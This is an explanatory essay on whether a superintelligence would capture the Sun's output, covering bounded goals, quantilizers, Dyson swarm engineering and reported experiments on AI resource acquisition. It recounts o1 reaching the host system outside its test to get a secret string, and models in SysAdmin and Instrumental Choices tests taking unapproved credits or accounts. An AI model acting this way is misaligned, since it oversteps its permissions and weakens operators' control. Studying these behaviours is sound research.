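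A satiable goal can still lead to a lot of building. Suppose each extra gigawatt costs the city machine a fixed amount of utility *c*, through risk or through damage to something it cares about. It expands until the next gigawatt is worth only *c*, which happens at

*x* = 1/√*c* − 1 gigawatts.

If *c* is one millionth, the machine stops at 999 gigawatts. If better technology makes *c* a million times smaller, it stops at about a million gigawatts, some 50 times what humanity uses now. It would continue until it captured the Sun's entire output only if *c* were below 7 × 10⁻³⁶ per gigawatt. A superintelligence might make *c* very small, so we shouldn't expect a city machine to stop near the output of a city's power station, but it would probably stop long before it used all the Sun's power.

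### Why a limit might not hold

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it makes some more. If we change the goal to exactly a million, it counts them again, checks its sensors and builds bigger computers to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. The target is finite, but the machine can always use more resources to become surer that it has met it.

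How much energy the machine would use for checking depends on how quickly its doubts shrink. If each count has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, six counts that agree leave a doubt of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is less than the city machine would gain from the other half of the Sun. Other doubts could be much harder to reduce. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that all the machine's sensors share the same flaw, and that using another half of the Sun's output would halve this chance. The machine would then gain 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly 200 million times the city machine's gain. So the wish to be certain can be a stronger reason to expand than the original goal. It's unclear, though, why more energy would help with this kind of doubt, since a flaw shared by a million sensors might also be shared by a trillion. Expanding would also make sense only if taking the star's whole output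 carried less than a one-in-two-billion risk of ruining the paperclips.

Another way to build in a limit is to make the machine a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term for people who stop searching once they find something acceptable. A satisficer might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing the paperclips. Bostrom objects that the plan with the highest chance also passes this test, and may be the first one the machine thinks of. Yudkowsky adds, in the essay that MIRI republished, that building a maximiser is another good-enough plan, and might be the one that takes the least effort.

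This is a good objection to satisficers, which have no reason either to build a maximiser or to avoid building one. It doesn't apply to the city machine, which is a maximiser whose goal levels off. If it builds a successor, it will try to build one that maximises the same function, because a successor with an insatiable goal might take the city's power supply. A limit in the goal is therefore much more stable than a limit on how hard the machine searches for good plans.

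Yudkowsky also argues that we probably won't get limited goals. He says that a utility function covering everything the machine knows about is simpler than one with extra machinery to confine it in space, time and effort, so training that doesn't aim for such limits will tend to leave them out of at least some of the machine's goals. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, he and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", and expect some of these preferences to be open-ended.

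If goals are independent, a machine with more of them is more likely to have an insatiable one. If each goal has a 1% chance of being insatiable, a machine with 100 goals has a 63% chance of having at least one insatiable goal, and a machine with 1,000 goals is almost certain to. Even a very weak insatiable goal can lead a machine to seek more. Suppose the city machine had a second goal that valued the Sun's whole output at one millionth of a perfectly run city. The other half of the Sun's output would then be worth 5 × 10⁻⁷ of a perfectly run city to it, about 190 billion times as much as before. The machine would try to get that half if the risk of falling back to one gigawatt were below one in a million.

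Goals that come from the same training are unlikely to be independent. If a machine learns from tasks that end after a day, all of its goals may end up with a time limit, or none of them may. A large collection of strange goals might also include some that count against building a Dyson sphere, such as a mild preference for leaving planets in one piece, which can cancel a mild desire to build one. Yudkowsky's claim that unlimited goals are simpler is a prediction about what training produces, and nobody knows how to measure it for a superintelligence.

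### The AI that went to live in the woods

Yudkowsky's simplest argument is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, the company would call that a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or one of a dozen startups would continue. AI companies promise to cure cancer and ageing, which an easygoing mind is unlikely to do. Yudkowsky also argues that training an AI on ever harder problems makes it "go hard" on them.

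Yudkowsky's example is OpenAI's model o1, which had to break into a piece of software in a 2024 security test. The software had failed to start because the testers made a mistake. The model scanned the network, found that it could reach the system that controlled the test machines, and started a new copy of the software with a command to print the secret text the model was looking for. Yudkowsky also mentions Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn. Someone could write a version that gives pawns away when it is sure of winning, but it would be more complicated.

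Both examples show that training can produce a machine that is very persistent at a task, but they are weaker evidence that it will seek more once the task is over. The model went to surprising lengths to get one piece of text, but after that the test gave it nothing more to pursue. Similarly, an extra pawn has no value to Stockfish after checkmate. A company that replaces every AI that gives up too early will get AIs that finish their tasks, and some tasks, such as finding a cure for cancer, can be finished.

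The company, however, will have another job for the AI the next day. If customers keep paying for more, human demand could drive a series of AIs with perfectly limited goals to use more energy every year. That is a reason to expect continued expansion under human direction, much as Dyson did, but it doesn't show that the machines themselves would be insatiable. The expansion could stop when people stopped paying for more.

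### Goals and designs with limits

The simplest limit is a deadline. Grace points out that someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time earning money for better chess lessons. A machine trying to calculate as many digits of pi as possible by Friday can always use more energy until then, but it can't build anything around the Sun in that time. Grace also suspects that companies have little reason to train AIs to care about the very distant future, since people often plan a few years ahead but rarely a hundred.

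Limits on where a machine acts and how much effort it uses need more careful wording. Suppose we forbid a machine to use more than 100 kilowatt-hours. It might use a little of that energy to design a second machine that has no limit. To prevent this, we would have to count everything that happens because of the first machine's decisions, which is hard to define. A penalty for side effects has the same difficulty, because almost any useful action changes the world.

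A goal can also count having too much as a failure. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta use the model of *homeostasis*, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature and other conditions within a range. Being too hot is as dangerous for an animal as being too cold. If the city machine's utility were −(*x* − 1)², its utility would be highest at exactly one gigawatt, and it would decline the Sun's output even if offered it. Bostrom's problem remains, since the machine might build many instruments to check that it had one gigawatt, but the power they used would move it away from its target.

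A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard a machine searches. It starts with the actions that a trusted source, such as a human worker, might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random according to those probabilities. This guarantees that any kind of action is at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was for the source.

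If *q* is 1%, and one in a billion human plans would lead to somebody enclosing the Sun, the quantilizer chooses such a plan with a probability of at most one in ten million. A maximiser would choose it every time if it ranked highest. The guarantee also covers plans to build a maximiser, which Yudkowsky's lazy genie-owner had no protection against. But over ten million decisions, the guarantee allows one such plan on average. A quantilizer's results are also no better than what a human might do on a very good day. Its owners could improve them by making *q* smaller, but that weakens the guarantee, so a quantilizer is the kind of AI that Yudkowsky expects a competitor to replace.

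In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler suggested that limited systems could do hard things by working together. Superintelligence might take the form of many separate services, each with its own task, budget and deadline. One service might design a drug, another check the design, and a third plan the trials. Together they could far surpass humans at medicine, though none of them would have a use for all the Sun's energy. The main objection is that people might still combine the services into one agent for convenience. However, the agents that companies build now usually have a definite task too.

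Bostrom and Carl Shulman call values *resource-satiable* if a modest share of all resources can satisfy them almost completely. Agents with such values can share much more easily. With a billionth of the Sun's output, the city machine would come within three parts in a billion of its best possible result, so it would have very little reason to fight over the rest. Two pi machines could also divide the Sun peacefully, but each would give up half of what it wanted.

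Some researchers are trying to train a similar attitude into existing models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents a model constitution that describes an agent with *constant absolute risk aversion* over its own resources. Such an agent makes the same choice about a given gamble whether it is rich or poor. Its utility can be written as 1 − *e*^(−*ax*), where *x* is its resources and a larger *a* means more caution. With *a* = 1 per gigawatt, 10 gigawatts give it more than 99.99% of the maximum utility. The researchers hope that an AI with bad goals but this attitude to risk would make a deal with humans instead of rebelling.

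The models learned the attitude without seeing the format of the benchmark's decisions, and did about as well as models trained directly on that format. On two of the four models, the method also generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of decisions. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the trait would last in a superintelligence that could change itself. Risk aversion also restrains an agent only when there is a risk. An agent with this utility still prefers more energy to less, so it would not object to a Dyson swarm that was safe and required no sacrifice.

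### When only one has to be insatiable

These designs are evidence against the claim that *every* superintelligence would want the Sun, and the city machine alone is a counterexample. They matter much less if there are many superintelligences, because only one has to be insatiable. Yudkowsky says humanity as a whole has kept striving for more, even though a great many people were content in peasant huts. He sees no natural course of AI development that produces only easygoing superintelligences, and the only solution he accepts is an international treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence.

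A deadline, quantilization or training in risk aversion limits only the machine it is applied to. With many developers, these measures keep the Sun intact only if everyone adopts them, or if those who do can stop those who don't. Other agents, however, can impose losses on a machine whatever its goals are. If taking the Sun would start a war that the pi machine expected to lose, it would hold back even though no amount of resources would ever be enough for it.

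Satiable agents could be good at resisting an insatiable one. Suppose the city machine controls a thousandth of the Sun's output and learns that the pi machine is about to take everything. It could use all but a millionth of its power to stop the pi machine and still be within three parts in a billion of its best possible result. Every gigawatt the pi machine uses to fight reduces the number of digits it can compute. A group of satiable superintelligences would therefore have the means and a strong motive to police an insatiable one, unless it had already become much stronger than they were.

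Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to prevent others from arising, since rivals would compete for resources and might destroy it. A rival might destroy the city machine too, so it also has a reason to prevent them. If the first superintelligence were satiable and became a singleton, it could block every insatiable successor, and it would no longer matter that only one has to be insatiable. But it might collect far more energy than the city needs, as a precaution against rivals it hadn't yet found, and so could look insatiable until it judged itself safe.

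### What present models do with limited targets

Language models are products of the sort of training that Yudkowsky's argument is about, so whether they treat limited goals as limited is relevant to it, even though they are not superintelligences. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) describes a simple test of this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one version, the model had to keep a number close to a target for 100 steps while random changes pushed it up or down. After each step the model could see its reward, which fell if the number was too high or too low. Each model had ten attempts, and both mostly succeeded.

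Both models often failed when they had two numbers to look after. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then started adding to the second number regardless of its level, and finished 227 above the target. In another, it added 15, then 20, then 25 in consecutive steps. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time and had overshot the target by 10,984, even though every addition lowered its reward.

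Another version had no upper target. The model could divide only ten units per step between two goals, and each goal brought less reward the more it already had. The best plan was to divide the units roughly evenly. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Haiku began this way but gave all ten units to the first goal from step 11 onwards, ending with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about balance helped a lot, but in at least one attempt with the hint, GPT-4o mini still ended up giving all ten units to one goal.

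The models seem to turn a limited goal into an unlimited one, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on unbounded maximisation. They also suggest that the models may simply have copied the pattern of their own recent answers, which fits the run of 15, 20, 25 rather well. A maximiser takes more because more is better by its own standard, but these models took more when the reward indicated that more was worse. Pihlakas and colleagues say that some attempts went well to the end and that models rarely recovered once they had gone wrong. They focus on describing the failures and give no overall failure rate, so the results show that small models can fail in this way but not how often they do.

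A very different experiment also found that a limited reward doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small game-playing agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three artificial needs, a bit like hunger, and could earn up to 0.75 points in total for relieving them. Some agents also had a button that reset their needs. Their best strategy was to press it once or twice and then finish the game, which earned at least 1.46 points in every layout Metoyer checked.

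Only 2 of 80 trained agents learned to solve the game with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents with the button still moved almost at random and hadn't become greedy. Deducting 0.1 points per press fixed the problem in every run, but with a deduction of 0.01, only 3 of 20 agents solved the game. So we can't infer what a trained system will do from the best strategy for its reward. This is a problem both for predicting a Dyson sphere from a utility function and for relying on a bounded utility function for safety.

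### Taking more than the task needs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether models given real tools take resources that nobody offered them. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were put in charge of a Linux computer and given 2,800 maintenance tasks in total. An AI judge looked for actions that went beyond what a task required, such as hoarding resources or adding unnecessary access rights. It flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%, and human checkers agreed with 40 of them. The average score for acquiring resources was 0.87%, with GPT-5-mini highest at 3.7%.

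To test the judge, the team also explicitly told a model to expand its privileges and role, and the judge detected this in all 40 runs. The low numbers are therefore probably not due to the judge missing cases, although the team had instructed it to ignore routine use of administrator rights. Excesses were more common when the work was difficult, occurring in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Some resulted from confusion. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to start the next task on the list before anyone had asked for it.

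Models look greedier in tests that offer them a stronger and a weaker tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more authority than they needed over 30% of the time. This may reflect carelessness more than ambition. The same paper cites an analysis of cloud computing accounts that used only 1% of the permissions their owners had given them, so people also grant and hold far more authority than they use.

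*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the most informative experiment, which varied the reasons for taking more resources. Ten models were given seven office-style tasks, each with an approved method and a forbidden or doubtful shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was running out of budget, and the model could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a computing job through an account with a higher quota than its own. Earlier work, such as the InstrumentalEval test (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025), had studied instrumental goals in narrower scenarios.

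The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the approved method didn't work, the number rose from 4 to 37 out of 210. When the shortcut was allowed, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless for the task than if it was useful. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

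This pattern suggests that the models took resources mainly because a task needed them, as instrumental convergence predicts, rather than to get as much as they could. In one attempt, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred that amount. An agent trying to maximise its credits would have checked how many the other team had. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

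### From kilowatts to the Sun

Tests like these can show what sort of goals present training methods produce, and whether a limited instruction stays limited over a long task. If models regularly kept collecting credits after the shortfall was gone, that would support Yudkowsky's view that training leaves limits out. So far the evidence fits better with models that overstep for a particular purpose, though the tasks are short and developers will train later systems differently.

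Small-scale tests can't distinguish an insatiable goal from a satiable one with a high limit. Going from one kilowatt to two doubles the city machine's utility to within about one part in a million, just as it doubles the pi machine's. The two begin to behave differently only as they approach a gigawatt. An experimenter who offered both machines a few more processors would see them try equally hard to get them, and might wrongly conclude that the city machine would enclose the Sun.

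We can just as easily conclude wrongly that an agent has enough. Yudkowsky says nobody has ever offered the universe to people who seem to have no ambition, so we can't be sure they would turn it down. The same uncertainty applies to a machine with a weak but insatiable goal. If it values the Sun's whole output at a millionth of a perfectly run city, then at that rate one extra kilowatt is worth 2.6 × 10⁻³⁰ of the city, too little for any test with kilowatts to detect.

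## How fast and how fully the Sun could be captured

Step 4 of the argument says that a superintelligence could capture nearly all of the Sun's output using an acceptable amount of resources. Whether it could depends more on how quickly machines can build more machines than on how much energy the work takes.

### Why a shell fails and a swarm works

A solid shell would need constant steering to keep it from drifting into the Sun, and it would also have to bear its own weight. McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, puts the strength it needs, divided by its density, at about

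*GM* / 2*R*

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the star's mass and *R* the shell's radius. At Earth's distance from the Sun, this is roughly seven times what graphene, one of the strongest known materials, can provide. Gravity also squeezes the shell, and thin sheets buckle easily under compression. McInnes speculates that sensors and motors could correct each buckle as it formed, because their signals would travel much faster than the buckle.

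McInnes found that a shell would stay in place if it surrounded the lighter of two bodies that orbit each other, and if that body had less than a ninth of their combined mass. This doesn't help with the Sun, because a shell around the heavier body is always unstable, and the Sun is by far the heaviest body in its system.

A swarm avoids these problems because each collector follows its own orbit, as a planet does, and needs only enough strength to hold itself together. The difficulty is keeping a vast number of collectors from colliding.

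### Dismantling Mercury

The best-known plan for building a swarm comes from *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a paper on whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg found that the launches would use about six hours of the Sun's output, so they needed a way to collect it.

The argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to reproduce any natural process, which includes making intelligent machines and machines that copy themselves. The second is that people can automate any task they can perform. If both are true, the size of a project is no obstacle, provided there is enough time and energy.

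Their collectors are mostly mirrors, which focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. The material comes from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and made mainly of iron and silicate. If the builders spread half of Mercury's mass over a sphere the size of its orbit, each square metre would get 3.9 kilograms, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. A film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by struts, would probably be enough. In his talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong called taking planets apart the conservative assumption. The daring assumption is that future materials will be good enough to make this unnecessary.

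The timescale depends on five more assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight that reaches a collector arrives back at Mercury as usable power.
2. Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
3. A tenth of the power goes into throwing material into space. The rest goes into processing it or is lost.
4. It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them into orbit.
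5. Half of the planet's material is usable.

The new collectors send power back to Mercury to lift material for more collectors. Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

The first round shows why the process is so fast. Sunlight at Mercury's average distance delivers about 9,100 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors provides 3 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts powers the launchers. Each kilogram takes about 9 megajoules to escape Mercury's gravity, so they can lift 34 kilograms a second. After five years they have lifted 5.3 million tonnes, and half of that makes about 680 square kilometres of collectors. If every five-year round multiplied the area by 680, six rounds, or 30 years, would be enough to surround the Sun. A stricter calculation, in which every load waits its full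 five years after launch, gives about 40 years, so the exact figure depends on the model's details.

On these figures, a collector repays the energy used to make it in less than three days, so the builders spend nearly all their time waiting for the factories. In the stricter calculation, making the collectors ten times less efficient lengthens the project by about 60%, while doubling the five-year delay lengthens it by about 80%.

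The weakest part of the plan is the assumption that the factories always keep up. In the last few years they would have to handle around two trillion tonnes of material a second. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that automated factories can build more factories, and they cite a 1980 NASA design for a self-copying lunar factory. But they don't calculate how large a factory is needed to process a given amount of rock, or how long the factories take to copy themselves.

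### Energy, doubling and heat

Taking Mercury apart against its own gravity would require about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in about 1.3 hours. Even if only a thirtieth of the captured light went into lifting material off the planet, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a complete swarm could supply that energy in less than two days. How long the project takes therefore depends on how quickly the swarm can grow from a small start.

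Growing from 1 gigawatt to the Sun's output means multiplying power by 3.8 × 10¹⁷, which takes about 58 doublings (2⁵⁸ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁷).

| Doubling time | Time from 1 gigawatt to the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 34 years |
| 1 year | 58 years |
| 5 years | 290 years |
| 23 years (3% growth a year) | 1,370 years |
| 70 years (1% growth a year) | 4,070 years |
| 500 years | 29,000 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan has an average doubling time of about seven months. The last row uses another design they describe, Robert Freitas's self-copying probe from 1980. The probe would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fusion fuel slowly, so it's a poor guide to solar-powered machines near the Sun. Starting with 1,000 gigawatts would save only ten doublings.

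Nobody knows which row applies to a superintelligence. Reproduction times in living things vary too widely to tell us, from as little as 20 minutes for some bacteria to the decades an oak takes to produce its first acorns. A superintelligence could presumably design much better factories than ours and run them without human delays, but it would still have to wait for ore to melt and for cargo to cross space.

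Heat could also slow the dismantling of Mercury. Suppose a tenth of the energy used ends up as heat inside the planet. With its surface at 1,000 kelvin, Mercury would need about 1,300 years to radiate that heat away. Doing so in four years would require a surface above 4,000 kelvin, hot enough to boil iron. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling Mercury's core and suggest that its heat might help power the work.

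The builders could deal with the heat in several ways. In this example it comes to about half a megajoule per kilogram, so the launched material could carry it away if it left 500 to 1,000 degrees hotter. The builders could also do most of the processing in orbit, where there is room for enormous radiators, or start with asteroids, which have much more surface for their mass. But each solution needs more equipment, which takes time to build. Three decades is a reasonable estimate of how long the feedback loop would take if factories and cooling never delayed it. A few centuries would allow far more time for setbacks and still be much shorter than Dyson's 3,000 years.

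### Collisions

Armstrong and Sandberg say that the collectors need careful coordination to avoid collisions but don't consider this a major difficulty. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, examined what happens when the coordination stops. A collector in a swarm with random orbits would typically first collide with another after roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky the swarm covers. A complete swarm would therefore last a year at most, while one that covered 1% of the sky would last about 100 times longer.

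Lacki calculates that in a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, a given collector would first be hit after about two months on average. But each collision produces many fragments, and even a small one can shatter a collector, so the swarm would be destroyed in only about two days.

Careful builders would plan the orbits rather than choose them at random. Two circular orbits of the same size around the same star always cross, so each ring of collectors needs a slightly different distance from the Sun. Lacki suggests tilting each ring a little more than the one inside it, so that neighbouring rings move in nearly the same direction and any collisions are gentle.

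The planets would gradually disturb this arrangement. Jupiter's pull can stretch steeply tilted circular orbits into long ovals, which then cross the others. Lacki estimates that planets like Jupiter and Saturn would destabilise an unmaintained swarm within a few million years. Rings tilted by less than about 39 degrees mostly escape this stretching, and they could intercept up to 63% of the Sun's light. *Dust to Dust* (2026) gives a lifetime of about a million years for a much sparser swarm of planet-sized screens, which an alien civilisation might use as a beacon.

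These results are for unmaintained swarms, but a superintelligence using a swarm would presumably maintain it. The collectors could steer without fuel by reflecting sunlight. Lacki calculates that over 1,000 years, sunlight could change a collector's speed by about 0.14 kilometres a second if the collector weighed as much per square metre as a layer of water one metre thick. Correcting a slightly oval orbit takes a change of around 0.3 kilometres a second, but such an orbit would take tens of thousands of years to develop. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors are about 250 times lighter per square metre, so they would be much easier to steer.

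Removing the planets would also reduce the disturbances. Taking Earth apart would require only about a week of the Sun's energy output, though throwing Jupiter out of the solar system would require more than a decade of it. A builder already taking planets apart for material would remove some of the disturbances in the process.

So collisions make a swarm fragile but not impossible. A tightly packed swarm might not survive if its control system failed for a few weeks. A rival might also be able to destroy it by causing the first few collisions.

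### Materials and temperature

Solar cells work badly when hot, so Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, favours building a sphere of them at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. The paper's example is a partial sphere that would capture 4% of the Sun's power and use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22% of the sky as seen from the Sun.

Mercury couldn't supply that much silicon. All of its silicate weighs about 10²³ kilograms, and much of that is oxygen. Peters told the magazine that the solar system contains enough material, with several possible ways to gather it. But the builder would need larger or more distant planets, and more time.

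This partial sphere would warm Earth by less than 3 kelvin. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete sphere outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 kelvin, because it would trap heat around Earth. This warming could be a stricter limit than the supply of silicon, but only for a builder that wants to keep people alive.

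Mirrors need much less material than solar cells. The lightest design is a *Dyson bubble*, in which the pressure of sunlight holds thin reflecting sails stationary around the Sun, so they don't need to orbit it. *Dyson Sphere FAQ* puts its mass at that of a small moon or large asteroid. Gravity and light pressure both weaken with the square of the distance, so the sails need the same mass per square metre at any distance, about 1.5 grams for a perfect mirror. At Mercury's distance, a complete bubble would need only about one five-thousandth of Mercury's mass, but its sails would have to be one-fifth as heavy per square metre as Armstrong and Sandberg's film.

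McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, found that a static swarm of such sails is generally unstable, but that a dense cloud of them could in principle stabilise itself. Lacki estimates that the Sun's brightening as it ages would push the sails out of the solar system within about 100,000 years unless they adjusted to it.

A swarm must also get rid of all the energy it absorbs. If a complete sphere radiated only outwards, it would settle at about 390 kelvin at Earth's distance from the Sun and 630 kelvin at Mercury's. Peters found that solar cells at about 400 kelvin could convert at most 25% of the light into electricity. Heat engines could do better. Their theoretical maximum efficiency is

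1 − *T*cold / *T*hot

where *T*hot is the temperature of the source and *T*cold the temperature at which the engine releases its waste heat. Sunlight has a temperature of about 5,770 kelvin, so the limit is 90% for a swarm at 600 kelvin and 95% for one at 300 kelvin.

That small improvement takes a lot of material. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so halving the temperature requires 16 times the radiating area. This helps explain a result in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023). For computing, or for work whose energy leaves the sphere, such as sending radio signals, a small, hot sphere is generally the best use of a given mass. Wright also found little or no benefit in nesting spheres, the central idea of Bradbury's matrioshka brain.

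### Is energy the scarce resource?

Physics sets a minimum energy for one part of computing. *Landauer's limit*, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, says that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun's whole output would then be enough to erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. Wright corrects the calculation for the extra entropy that waste heat carries when it leaves as light, which can raise the figure by up to a third.

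A colder computer can do more computation per joule, but not necessarily more per kilogram. Halving the temperature halves the energy needed to erase a bit, but radiating the same power then takes 16 times the radiator area. With a fixed radiator area, a computer running twice as hot erases eight times as many bits per second, provided its parts can tolerate the heat. The best temperature therefore depends on whether the builder runs short of energy or matter first.

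Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. It erases information because a 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A *reversible* computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it could use much less energy than *kT* ln 2 per step.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the limits of computing, has used this as an argument against Dyson spheres. He expects advanced computers to be reversible, very cold because heat causes errors, and small because signals take time to cross a large machine. They would run short of suitable matter, especially the rarer metals, long before they ran short of energy. Sunlight would mostly hinder such a computer, which would need shielding from it, and a Dyson sphere would make the computer hotter and more spread out.

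Designing better computers may also matter more than building more of them. Cannell points out that nobody in the nineteenth century turned all the Earth's useful metal into mechanical computers. While designs are improving quickly, it makes more sense to work on the next one than to fill the solar system with copies of the current one. This gives a machine a good reason to wait, but the reason weakens as the machine's designs approach the limits of physics.

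The main reply is that a machine could use energy for things other than thinking. It would need energy to dig up planets, refine metals, cool its computers and launch probes, and it might want to make rare elements out of common ones. Cannell accepts some of these uses but expects most to be temporary. Even so, if a collector takes days or even years to gather the energy used to build it, a machine with a large temporary need would have a good reason to build many.

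A machine could also run short of matter while still needing a huge amount of energy. The four rocky planets have a combined mass of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ kilograms, so the Sun's output could supply 32 watts for every kilogram of them. A human brain uses about 14 watts per kilogram. If a machine turned all four planets into computers that used as much power per kilogram as a brain, it would run out of planets before sunlight, as Cannell predicts, but it would already be using 44% of the Sun's output. If its computers needed only a thousandth as much power, it would capture less than a tenth of 1% of the Sun's output, which is still about nine billion times what humanity uses now.

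Cannell's view is therefore a better argument against a *complete* Dyson sphere than against large-scale solar collection. A machine would leave the Sun almost entirely alone only if its computers ran on extremely little power and it had hardly any other use for energy. This leaves aside whether it would do better to save energy for a colder universe or to take the Sun apart.

No known law of physics prevents a swarm from capturing nearly all of the Sun's light, though the swarm could turn only part of that light into useful work. There is also no obvious physical stopping point along the way. Going from 1% of the Sun's output to all of it takes fewer than seven doublings, or about four years at Armstrong and Sandberg's pace, if there is enough material. But a machine that needed only a billionth of the Sun's output could stop there and maintain a much smaller swarm, which would be far less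 likely to destroy itself. Whether it continued would depend on what it wanted the rest of the energy for.

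## Whether resources should be used at once or saved

According to step 5 of the argument, a superintelligence would lose more by waiting than by hurrying, so it would capture the Sun's energy soon. But "capture" can mean three things. A machine *claims* a resource when it reaches it and takes control, *secures* it by protecting it from rivals, accidents and waste, and *consumes* it by using it up. A company that buys an oil field, fences it and leaves the oil in the ground for 30 years has claimed and secured the oil but hasn't consumed any. A superintelligence might likewise hurry to claim and secure everything within reach, then take a trillion years to consume it.

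### What a year's delay loses

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so every year more distant galaxies move forever out of reach. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give this as a reason time would matter to a superintelligence.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates how much of the universe moves out of our reach each year. A signal that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years, a region that includes about 20 billion galaxies. That distance shrinks by about one light year per year, so the region loses about three galaxies and about one part in 5 billion of its volume annually.

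| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still in reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |

The percentages are much the same for slower spacecraft, down to about 2% of the speed of light. All of these percentages are based on a constant density of dark energy, which drives the acceleration. If the acceleration stopped, this reason for haste could disappear.

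The loss of galaxies is a reason to claim them quickly, but doing so doesn't require a full Dyson sphere. In 25 days, a swarm that collected only 1% of the sunlight could gather enough energy to launch all of Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic probes.

Stars also burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light. How much a machine loses by waiting depends on how it gets energy from the Sun. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so if the machine can only collect sunlight, each year of waiting wastes about one part in 5 billion of the remaining supply. But a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its whole life. If the machine could convert most of the Sun's mass into energy, each year of waiting would waste only about seven parts in 10¹⁴ of the supply.

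Rivals and accidents are much stronger reasons to hurry. Suppose a machine that hasn't yet spread beyond the solar system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing everything. If it waits a million years, it has only a 37% chance of surviving, while the expansion of the universe puts just 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach. It could reduce the danger by sending copies of itself elsewhere. If it keeps ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in any century, and replaces any losses at the end of each century, the chance of losing all ten at some point in 1.4 trillion years is about one in seven billion. A design flaw that all the copies shared, or an enemy, could still destroy them together.

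Competition can also lead an agent to use resources at once, because rivals may take whatever it saves. In *On eating the sun*, Jessica Taylor distinguishes a coordinated future, in which everyone in effect acts as one agent, from an uncoordinated one. In the uncoordinated future, whoever has more machines has an advantage, so each competitor has a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines before somebody else does.

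### Speed against safety

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the classic estimate of what is lost by delay. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars, and that each star's resources could power 10⁴² computer operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at a time, and each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives. With only biological humans, 10 billion per star, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives a second.

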